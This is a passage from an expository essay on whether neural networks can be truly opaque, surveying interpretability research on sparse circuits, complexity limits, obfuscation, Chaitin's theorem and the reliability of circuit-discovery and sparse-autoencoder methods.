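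One of these circuits shows mechanistically how the model matches a closing quotation mark, single or double, to the opening one. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to draw on a whiteboard. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later part of the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

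The researchers picked three circuits to interpret because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists this as a problem. In his post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train a special model a "downside" that the team accepts in return for cleaner circuits. Because of the computing power required, the makers of today's most capable language models don't have a practical alternative that is readable.

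A neat circuit may also fail to match what the model does. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the finding about smaller circuits, but also tested a nonsense task in which the answer is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". Because the search can find a circuit even for a nonsense task, finding one is weak evidence that the model was already using it.

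Another of Drori's tests used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged ___", where the answer is "him". During the search for circuits, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by detecting Mia's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right, so it must have been doing something else. Drori blames the method of extracting circuits and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea.

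Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study single weights, so they don't have to choose a task. They set one weight to zero, collect the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule describing them. Then they test the rule on new text. It passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. They reject any rule that covers more than half the text because it is too broad.

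| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 0.4% |

For one weight in the sparse code model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from". A rule like this describes when the weight matters, but not what it computes. Most of the surviving weights failed the test even in the sparse models, although some may follow patterns too complicated for the kind of rule the researchers allowed.

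It would take less compute to train an ordinary network and delete weights afterwards. Zhang (2026) tried this with an image classifier in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. The remaining weights formed more distinct groups, but the circuits for recognising particular kinds of object got no smaller. Each circuit used an average of 15% of the 74,160 nodes (about 11,000) in the original network, and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the main set of pruned networks. Deleting connections from a trained network evidently isn't a substitute for training one to work with few connections.

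### Putting a readable model in the middle

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) agrees with Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but thinks her remedy has become impractical in many areas because decision trees cannot replace large language models. The paper proposes a "Glassbox" system in which a language model reads the input and a separate, transparent model makes the decision.

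The transparent part is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that specify how each variable depends on those pointing to it. Experts would draw it up in advance. For a benefits claim, the variables would include income, residency, employment status and contribution record. A language model would extract these from the claimant's documents, and the Bayesian network would check whether they are consistent and send any contradictions back to be rechecked. It would then calculate the result, and a language model would put that into words. A claimant who disagreed could challenge a particular variable or dependency.

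Leonelli presents this as a design with unsolved problems, including how to translate a language model's output into probabilities the Bayesian network can use and when to stop sending contradictions back.

The language model would also be as opaque as before. Suppose a claimant writes in a letter that her contract ended in March but that she still helps out on Saturdays, and the language model records her as employed. If nothing else in the file contradicts this, the Bayesian network will make valid inferences from a false premise. Officials could find and correct the wrong entry, which is an advantage, but they still wouldn't know why the language model misread the letter.

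### The replacement and the original

If a court replaced COMPAS with three rules, it would no longer need an explanation of COMPAS, but nobody would understand COMPAS any better. Similarly, an engineer could replace alarm network A with network B, explain B perfectly, and still be wrong about how A would have responded to the faulty wiring. Where Rudin's argument succeeds, people can do without a black box for a particular task, but that does not establish whether anyone could ever work out how the black box operates. Likewise, the lack of a simple replacement for large language models does not show that they are truly opaque.

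A replacement can help people understand the original if they test the connection between the two. Gao and colleagues found that long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability, suggesting that those models may count brackets in a similar way. The team also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model with only four layers, using "bridges" to translate between the sparse and dense models' internal activity. When the researchers changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

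## Arguments that truly opaque systems exist

Showing that a system is truly opaque requires a reason why nobody could ever work out its mechanism. Proposed reasons include the system's size, behaviour too irregular to summarise, questions whose answers take too long to compute, deliberate scrambling, and concepts humans cannot grasp. Even a successful argument might apply only to systems that someone could build in theory, not to the networks that training produces.

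### Too many weights to read

A person who read one weight a second without ever stopping would need about 31,700 years to read a trillion of them. The argument from size runs as follows:

- Some networks have more weights than any person could read.
- A person who cannot read all the weights cannot understand how the network works.
- So nobody can understand how these networks work.

The arithmetic settles the claim about reading, but the link between reading and understanding is less certain. The philosopher Anders Søgaard offers a way to examine that link.

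Søgaard calls a network *inference-opaque* when experts cannot, on inspection, explain in general why its inputs lead to its outputs. A network is *training-opaque* when experts cannot, on inspection, explain in general how its training data led to its weights. A doctor might justify a diagnosis by pointing to a patch on an X-ray, or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms. Inference-opacity rules out the first kind of explanation, and training-opacity rules out the second.

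To find out what causes each kind of opacity, Søgaard takes a model that people can follow, such as a small decision tree, adds one of five properties of neural networks, and asks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing a property from a neural network would be a worse test, because the network might still be opaque for another reason.

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
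|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Values on a sliding scale | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Outputs not proportional to inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Parts with no meaning assigned in advance | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training on small batches in a random order | No | Yes, unless every order gives the same result |

ReLU is nonlinear, but people can follow it, just as taxpayers can follow an income tax with a threshold. A hidden unit that combines two inputs can be as easy to understand as mass, which combines volume and density. No reader could follow a decision tree with millions of nested questions, but its size does not make it training-opaque, because each question may reflect a simple statistic of the training data. A network with only two weights can be training-opaque if they were adjusted on thousands of examples in an order nobody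 recorded.

Søgaard also argues that a network's history cannot make it inference-opaque. Random initialisation could produce exactly the weights that another network reached through training, though this is extremely unlikely. The two networks would be equally hard to follow despite their different histories.

Søgaard's result about size applies only to understanding a model "upon inspection". A computer can still summarise a decision tree that is too large for people to read. Søgaard recommends approximating large models with smaller ones, though he accepts that a shorter account will usually be less faithful.

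Testing one property at a time may also miss how properties combine. Size and instrumentality together are a bigger obstacle than size alone, because when the parts of a large model have no assigned meanings, investigators must work out what to summarise before they can start summarising. But an investigator with tools might still overcome this obstacle, so size makes trained networks opaque only to people who try to understand them by reading them. Size does not show that any system, real or possible, is truly opaque.

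### No shorter description

One could reply that tools help only if the system can be summarised. A chessboard pattern can be described without listing every square, but describing a record of coin tosses usually requires listing every toss. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because one can add a translator to the program.

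Most strings have almost no shorter description, for much the same reason that most boxes of switches have no short summary: there are too few short programs to go round. There are 2^n strings of n bits. To shorten one by more than 10 bits, a program must have at most n − 11 bits, and the number of such programs is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11) = 2^(n−10) − 1

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of a given length can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter. The same holds for yes/no functions, because a table of a function's outputs is a string of bits. The argument for opacity is that most functions have no explanation, because an explanation must be shorter than the thing it explains.

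*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) develops this into a theory of explaining AI. Rao defines an explanation as a function that approximates the system, and counts it as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is below some threshold. The paper's "complexity gap theorem" is that any explanation significantly simpler than the system must give a different output for at least one input. The proof is that if the outputs always matched, the explanation's program would also compute the system, which would then be simpler than supposed. One mismatch in a trillion inputs satisfies the theorem, so it allows very good explanations.

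Rao makes a stronger claim about random functions, that for almost every yes/no function, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table gets at least a quarter of the outputs wrong. This cannot be right, because a shorter explanation can do better. The table for the box with 20 switches and one lamp has 1,048,576 bits. An explanation could list 60% of the outputs, using about 629,000 bits, and guess whichever answer is more common among the rest. It would be wrong about at most half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of all settings. Rao's proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, or roughly 189,000 bits for this box.

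The paper also considers functions whose outputs change no faster than a fixed rate as their inputs change. One way to describe such a function is to divide each input's range into, say, 10 intervals and record one output for each combination of intervals. Two inputs give 100 combinations, and 100 inputs give 10^100. Rao considers this growth unavoidable when explaining such functions. But a function that always outputs 0 also meets the condition, and explaining it doesn't require listing the combinations.

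Training does not draw functions at random, and a network that generalises to new examples has usually learned some of the patterns in its task.

The length of a description also doesn't determine how intelligible it is. A telephone directory is long and hard to compress, but easy to understand. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random weights and learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. If the hardware behaves the same way every time, the training program, the rules of chess and the random seed determine every weight. This description is probably far shorter than the list of weights, but a player couldn't learn from it why AlphaZero gives up a bishop.

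Rao's definition also leaves out the mechanism, because it treats an AI system only as a function from inputs to outputs. Alarm networks A and B would count as the same system on the four proper inputs. Rao assumes that only short functions are interpretable, and concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error at the same time. A regulator who wanted to know how a system worked, and would accept a long answer, could reject that assumption.

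A circuit of a million logic gates, connected at random, is a more promising candidate for true opacity. Anyone can read what each gate does, but there is almost certainly no higher-level description like "it counts the sensors." The circuit is as transparent as the directory if understanding it just means knowing how its gates are connected, but nobody will ever understand it if understanding requires a pattern that a person can grasp. On that more demanding view, the argument shows that a truly opaque system is possible, though not that training has ever produced one.

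Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility* concerns time rather than length. A process is irreducible if there is no shortcut to its outcome, so that finding out what it does takes about as much work as running it. His best-known example, Rule 30, starts with a row of white cells containing a single black one. In each new row, a cell is black if exactly one of these statements is true of the row above:

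- The cell to the left was black.
- The cell itself or the cell to the right was black.

With 1 for black, the first four rows of Rule 30 are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The rows soon look disorderly, and finding the colour of the middle cell in row one million generally requires running the rule. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling a precise version of the question of whether there is a shortcut.

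Like the double pendulum, Rule 30 is difficult to predict, but its mechanism can be described in two bullet points. Irreducibility is even less of an obstacle for an image classifier. The classifier passes a picture through a fixed number of layers and stops, so running it is already a quick way to predict its output. Irreducibility may matter more for training, since training a network might be the only way to find out what it will learn, but that would not prevent someone from understanding the finished network.

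### Questions that take too long to answer

Someone who can't read a network can still ask a computer specific questions about it. The argument from computational hardness is that the important questions would take even a computer too long:

- To understand a network, people need answers to certain questions about it.
- No fast method can answer those questions for every network.
- So there are networks that people cannot understand.

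Computer scientists sort problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is in P if some method always solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. For problems in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, though finding one may take much longer. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

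Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied these classes to explanations of single decisions. For a bank that decides loans from a form with yes/no questions, their queries would be:

- *Minimum change:* can the applicant reverse the decision by changing at most k answers?
- *Minimum sufficient reason:* do some k or fewer answers guarantee the decision, whatever the others are?
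- *Check a sufficient reason:* do these particular answers guarantee it?
- *Count completions:* if these answers stay fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval?

They compared decision diagrams (a family that includes decision trees), single units that add up weighted inputs, and networks with several layers of ReLU units.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Single units | Multilayer networks |
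|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

In a coNP problem, a computer can quickly check the answer "no" by looking at a counterexample, just as it can quickly check the answer "yes" in an NP problem. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly. #P problems involve counting solutions. Under a further assumption, the minimum-change query also gets harder as networks get deeper, for instance from certain 6-layer networks to certain 36-layer ones.

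The table fits the common opinion that networks are harder to interpret than trees. But finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, where a person can follow every branch, so some questions about a transparent model can still be hard to answer. All four queries are also requests for post-hoc explanations. If their hardness made networks impossible to understand, it would be a problem for post-hoc explanation too. It therefore doesn't support the view that post-hoc explanation is the only way left to understand a network when its mechanism can't be understood.

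Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find the neurons inside a network that account for its behaviour. A *sufficient circuit* is a set of neurons that reproduces some of the network's behaviour on its own. Finding one below a given size is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit must match the network on every possible input. For a single input, it is also NP-complete to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or a small set that makes the network respond as it did to another input when their activity is copied from that input. Sufficient circuits are hard to find even in networks with few layers, and finding a nearly minimal one is also hard.

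Circuits can look right and then fail on new sentences, as many of Drori's pronoun circuits did. This may be partly because a circuit that works on one input does not necessarily work on every input.

Some queries are easier. A computer can quickly find all the neurons that respond strongly to every picture in one set and weakly to every picture in another. It can also quickly find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the behaviour on one input and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. One way to find such a circuit is to delete neurons one at a time until the behaviour fails, then put the last one back. This takes at most 100 tests in a network of 100 neurons, whereas a search for the smallest circuit has about 10^30 possible sets of neurons to consider. However, the quasi-minimal circuit may include many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues think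 a widely used method of automated circuit discovery sometimes works because it solves this easier problem.

New methods can be fast without contradicting the theorems. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method whose computation is proportional to L(L − 1), where L is the number of locations in the model that researchers want to connect. All else equal, going from 10 locations to 20 multiplies the computation by just over four. The method does not guarantee finding the smallest circuit that behaves correctly on every input, and it is this kind of guarantee that makes the problem so hard.

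The hardness results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. A loan form with 100 yes/no answers has about 79 million versions with at most five answers changed, and a computer could try them all on a small network in minutes. With 1,000 answers and up to ten changes, there are more than 10^23 versions, too many to try. But people do solve many large NP-complete problems in practice. Adolfi and colleagues note that the single-input versions of their circuit problems can be translated into a well-studied logic problem that good software exists for.

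Trained networks might also have some structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but say the evidence so far is against it, since current methods often disagree or find circuits that do not match the network. That is a good reason to be cautious about any one method, but not to think that understanding is impossible, because people rarely need the *smallest* circuit. An engineer can understand how an alarm works even if the explanation includes a hidden unit the alarm could do without.

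If the usual assumptions hold, the theorems rule out a fast method that answers these questions for every network. They do not show that any particular network, trained or untrained, is impossible to understand. Each network has a finite number of circuits, so an exhaustive search would find the answer given enough time.

### Deliberately scrambled programs

Someone could deliberately build an opaque system. *Obfuscation* turns a program into another that does the same thing but is hard to understand. Ideally, people could learn nothing from the scrambled code that they could not learn by trying inputs and looking at outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

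Cryptographers turned to a weaker guarantee called *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, and one of them is scrambled, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power should be able to do better than guess which one it was. If an engineer treated alarm networks A and B as programs with four possible inputs, made them the same length and scrambled one, a burglar with the complete scrambled code could not work out whether the original counted the sensors or compared them.

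In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator, assuming that several mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Nobody has proved that they are, and the assumptions would fail if P = NP. If they hold, a programmer can build a secret key into a program that encrypts messages, publish all of the code, and still prevent readers from extracting the key and decrypting other people's messages.

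This is the most concrete case for a system that stays opaque to people who have every line of its code. But the guarantee is about hiding the original program, not about making the scrambled one hard to understand. For the alarm, an obfuscator could meet it by replacing both A and B with the same four-row table, which would hide which network the engineer started with, though anyone could see how the table worked. Even with the encryption program, cryptographers understand the general construction but lack the key. Whether lacking the key makes the program opaque to them depends on whether the key is one of its epistemically relevant elements.

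There are two further problems with calling such a program truly opaque. First, the person who wrote the original knows how it works, although a machine could avoid this by generating the original, scrambling it and then deleting the original. Second, a search would eventually find the key. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, and a computer testing a billion billion of them every second could need more than 10^51 years. The key is therefore safe in practice, but because of a lack of time rather than a limit on what human minds can grasp.

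The argument also applies to neural networks, at least those built by hand. Barceló and colleagues prove that a computer can quickly turn any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates into a relu network that does the same thing. NOT becomes relu(1 − x), and AND with two inputs becomes relu(x1 + x2 − 1), which is the second hidden unit of network A. An engineer could therefore make a neural network carry out a scrambled program. People who control a model's training can also hide behaviour in it that others find hard to detect. But people do these things on purpose, and the argument gives no reason to think that gradient descent would scramble a network by itself.

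### Concepts that people might not have

The last argument concerns what a network learns to represent. Florian Boge distinguishes *how-opacity*, which concerns how training changes a network in response to data, from *what-opacity*, which concerns what the network has learned. Engineers could know exactly how training adjusted each weight and still not know what the network had learned from the data.

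Paul Humphreys calls a similar problem "representational opacity". As Ratti explains, a network's representations are *implicit*, meaning that people have to infer what they refer to, often without knowing how. They are also *distributed*, because one feature may involve many units and one unit may help represent many features. In psychiatry, for example, experts can give a model measurements they already understand, such as cortical thickness. If the model builds its own features from brain scans instead, those features may not correspond to anything psychiatrists have a name for.

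Put as an argument for true opacity, this becomes:

- Some networks rely on internal features that match no existing human concept.
- Humans could never acquire concepts for some of those features.
- Nobody can understand a network without concepts for the features it relies on.
- So some networks are truly opaque.

The claim that needs support is that humans could *never* acquire the concepts. Humphreys and Alvarado only ask whether some representations are "permanently unknowable", and Humphreys says that people are "perhaps" unable to interpret them. People often learn unfamiliar concepts. For example, few children have a concept of a derivative, but many acquire one at school.

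In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) claims that it is impossible to know which algorithm a deep network carries out because the algorithm develops by itself during training. That doesn't follow, because people can find out how something works even if nobody designed it. They discovered that the human heart pumps blood and how its valves work. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that one of their models averaged its open brackets without being programmed to.

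Ratti's own reply to Humphreys is that opacity matters for some scientific purposes and not for others. In cancer genomics, a model may use so many features that biologists cannot turn it into an account of how a cancer develops. They can still use it to sort tumours into types and check the results against clinical and laboratory measurements. This is a reasonable defence of using such models, but it does not make their representations easier to understand. A model that fails to explain cancer is also not necessarily opaque, because researchers could know exactly how it sorts tumours and still not know what causes them.

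A case from mathematics that Duede describes is a better test of whether people can get new concepts with a network's help. The mathematicians were studying knots, which are closed loops in space, and suspected a link between their geometric and algebraic properties. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity called the signature from a list of geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then measured how strongly each geometric quantity affected the network's error, and three stood out: a number λ, and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ. From these they defined a new quantity:

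natural slope = real part of (λ / μ)

They made a conjecture connecting the natural slope to the signature, and after revising it they proved a theorem.

The mathematicians had no concept of natural slope when they started, and now anyone who knows what a complex number is can calculate it. They worked it out themselves after looking at which inputs mattered for the network's predictions, so the network may have made those predictions without using natural slope. A network can therefore lead people to a new concept even if they do not know what concepts, if any, the network uses.

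Schut and colleagues (PNAS, 2025) came closer to testing what-opacity by extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters. If a grandmaster can learn a concept that only a machine had used before, the concept was unfamiliar but not unknowable. Success with some concepts does not guarantee success with all of them, and a player might learn to find the right move in certain positions without being able to say what those positions have in common. Knowing a few of AlphaZero's concepts would also not be enough to explain how the whole network chooses a move. Still, people who think humans can never understand some of its concepts need to say how those concepts differ from the ones grandmasters can learn.

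They could answer that some features depend on too many things at once. Nobody could learn to recognise a feature that depended on 10,000 measurements with no pattern among them. But this is the same difficulty as with the random circuit, and it would be just as great if all the measurements were familiar.

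## Why it is hard to show that a given system is opaque

Someone can show that people can understand a system by producing an account of how it works and letting others check it. Showing that nobody will ever understand it is harder, because that requires ruling out every possible account, including those that use concepts nobody has thought of yet.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin met a simple version of this problem as a student. In *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, he recalls a course at Columbia University in the early 1960s where students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. A student could show that 28 instructions were enough to print the prime numbers by handing in the program, but only a proof could have shown that 27 were too few, no matter how long the class had tried and failed to write a shorter program.

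### A limit on what anyone can prove

Chaitin later found that proofs of this kind are usually impossible. His theorem limits what a consistent formal system can prove about a string's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

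Chaitin (1971), in *Computational Complexity and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, proved that every consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic has a limit L. The system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above L, even though almost all strings do.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that a program for checking proofs in some system takes 10,000 bits (a made-up figure), and that the system can prove that some string has a complexity above 20,000 bits.

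1. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, shortest first.
2. Make it stop at the first proof that a particular string has a complexity above 20,000, and print that string.
3. This program needs 10,000 bits for checking proofs and 15 more to write the number 20,000 in binary, so it is about 10,015 bits long.
4. A program of 10,015 bits has now printed a string that supposedly no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print.

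So the statement that the system proved is false. But a consistent system cannot prove a false statement of this kind. Running the short program step by step would also prove that the string has a low complexity, and the system would contradict itself. No such proof can exist, then, and the same reasoning rules out proofs for larger numbers, because even a million takes only 20 bits to write. (Chaitin counted the parts of an idealised computer instead of bits, but the argument is the same.)

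Suppose someone tosses a coin 30,000 times and writes down the results as a string. There are far fewer programs of up to 20,000 bits than possible strings of this length, so the chance that one of those programs prints this string is below 1 in 2^9,999. Anyone can be practically certain that the string's complexity is above 20,000, but nobody can prove it in the system from the example. According to the mathematics wiki nLab, a system may be able to prove that infinitely many strings lie above its limit without being able to prove it of any particular string. Proving that a string is simple is much easier, because one can run a short program that prints it.

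Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, shows that the limit depends on an arbitrary choice about how to number programs, so a stronger set of axioms need not raise it. Chaitin's comparison to deriving a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms is therefore misleading. Suppose a string's complexity is the number of the first program on a list that prints it. Let program 0 search for a proof that some string has a complexity above 0, and print that string if it finds one. If the search succeeded, the string's complexity would be 0, contradicting the proof. With this list, the limit is zero even for the standard axioms of set theory. Baez (2016), in *Surprises in Logic*, calls the limit "surprisingly low", but it doesn't measure how much mathematicians can understand.

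The theorem doesn't show that any neural network is opaque. It concerns programs that reproduce a string exactly, however long they take to run, whereas an explanation can leave out details, and a short program may explain nothing. It also doesn't rule out every proof that a system lacks a short description. For the box with 20 switches and one lamp, a computer could in principle run every program of up to 100 bits for a billion steps and establish that none prints the box's table in that time. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 such programs, so the search is infeasible in practice.

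The theorem does show that a claim can be true of almost everything and still impossible to prove of anything in particular. The claim that a network is opaque because nothing much shorter than its list of weights could describe it may be of this kind. Proving true opacity in general looks even harder, because nobody can list all the concepts that people might one day use in an explanation, whereas a computer can list all possible programs.

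### What neuroscience made of a games console

Without a proof that a system is opaque, people usually point out that experts have studied it with good tools and still cannot explain it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how strong this kind of evidence is by applying neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understood completely.

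The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier team had removed the casing from a nearly identical chip, photographed the silicon under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors. From that map, Jonas and Kording could simulate the processor and record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second. They started up three games on it, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated them as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours. Like people who study neural networks, they could measure everything and remove any part.

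| What they did | What they found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Removed one transistor at a time | 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 1,565 for none, and some for just one | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few responded strongly to brightness | The five they displayed had no direct role in setting it |
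| Averaged the activity of each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Tested whether one region's past activity helped predict another's | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator (which holds results) on the registers (which store numbers) | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reduced all the activity to six underlying signals | Signals that followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both are real, but say little about how the chip processes information |

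Some of these findings were correct, but together they did not explain how the processor works. As computer science students learn, the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by adding the numbers in two registers) and moves on to the next one.

The methods failed partly because of how the experiment was done. Starting up a game involves many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also applied the standard methods in a fairly simple way. Still, the chip should have been easier to explain than a trained network, because people designed it in neat modules, whereas nobody designed the network's internal features. A researcher who knew only these results might have concluded that the chip could not be understood.

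A failure to understand a system is stronger evidence that it is opaque when the same methods rarely fail on systems that people *can* understand. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is truly opaque, and uses methods that always fail on truly opaque systems. A failure raises that probability to only about 53% if the methods also fail on 90% of understandable systems, but to about 91% if they fail on just 10%. One chip isn't enough to estimate the failure rate on understandable systems for brain research, let alone for research on neural networks, but it is a good reason not to assume that the rate is low.

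### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Success can mislead people too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network on the alarm function, XOR. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every possible circuit.

They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own, and found 85 such circuits. Then they tried to label each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "at least one sensor is on", that fit the unit's activity. On average, each circuit had about 536 sets of labels that fit, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

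They also tried the opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for the units that carry it out. They changed one of the algorithm's intermediate values, made the matching change in the network, and checked whether the two still gave the same output. They tested only two of their 56 candidate algorithms this way, and both got perfect scores, in a total of 159 different mappings onto the network. A researcher who stopped at the first success could have published any one of these mappings as the network's mechanism.

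The problem grew worse in larger networks. As each hidden layer went from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

This does not mean that the network runs thousands of algorithms or has no definite mechanism, because the circuit test shows only that part of the network *could* do the job alone, not that the whole network relies on it. A box could contain both alarm networks, A and B, and ring if either outputs 1. Each network would pass the test because it can do the whole job without the other. An investigator who found only B would correctly predict the box's response to every proper input. But if a wiring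 fault made both sensors read 0.5, the investigator would predict silence, and the box would ring because A outputs 1.

A stricter test would require an explanation to account for every part of the network, or give a causal reason for leaving a part out. Investigators could also prefer the smallest circuit that passes, but the researchers doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes statistical tests that can assess a circuit without searching through all the alternatives.

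These experiments used tiny networks. The problem might be smaller in large language models, where nobody can count all the circuits, but there are signs of it there too. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes work on transformers in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuit that researchers found for a behaviour. If a circuit depends on the wording of the prompts, it is hard to know how much of it reflects the model itself.

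Some philosophers are less worried about having several explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without deciding that only one of these is real. The point holds for explanations at different levels of detail, but it doesn't help when two explanations predict different results for the same experiment, as "it counts the sensors" and "it compares the sensors" do for the faulty wiring.

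### Meaningful features in networks that have learned nothing

A tool can also appear to find meaning where nothing has been learned. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that splits the activity of one layer into candidate features. It re-expresses that activity using a much longer list of units, only a few of which may be active at a time, and then has to rebuild the original activity from those few. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for something recognisable, such as legal language.

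There are often tens of thousands of these units, so researchers use a language model to describe them. The model reads passages that activate a unit and writes a short explanation. A language model then uses the explanation to judge whether the words marked in new passages are the ones that activate the unit. If its judgments are accurate, the unit gets a high interpretability score.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) calculated these scores for the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then replaced the trained weights with random numbers and calculated them again. A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, yet in many cases, especially with the larger models, its scores were close to those of the trained one. The scores fell to around chance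 when the researchers fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word.

The likely reason is that text already has a lot of structure. Even a random network will tend to respond in a similar way each time it receives the word "import". A unit that reacts to that word is easy to describe, even though the reaction didn't come from training. Heap and colleagues aren't sure whether random networks only preserve this structure or also strengthen it.

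They did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different words activated each unit. In later layers of the trained networks, units responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract features. In the random networks, units kept responding to one word or a few. So the tool did find something extra in the trained networks, but the usual score failed to detect it.

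In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activity made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others rare, as in real networks. All four autoencoders rebuilt the activity well, accounting for about 71% of its variation. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%.

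The same researchers tried a different check on real language models. They fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to random, so that it could learn much less than usual. A fully trained autoencoder got an interpretability score of 0.90, and the best restricted version got 0.87, which would probably have impressed people who saw only that score.

### What could count as evidence

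The best way to test how reliable a method's results are is to try it on systems whose mechanism is already known. Jonas and Kording recommend using processors for this, and Korznikov and colleagues did it with artificial features. For whole algorithms, researchers can use Tracr, which turns written instructions into a network. One person writes the instructions, and another has to recover them from the weights alone.

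Such a test should record how often the method misses a mechanism that is there, and how often it reports one that isn't. If it rarely misses mechanisms, its failure on a new network is better evidence of opacity, and if it rarely reports false ones, its success is better evidence of transparency. Networks with random weights are useful for measuring false reports. Tracr's networks are tidier than trained ones, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a language model, and one that succeeds may still fail there.

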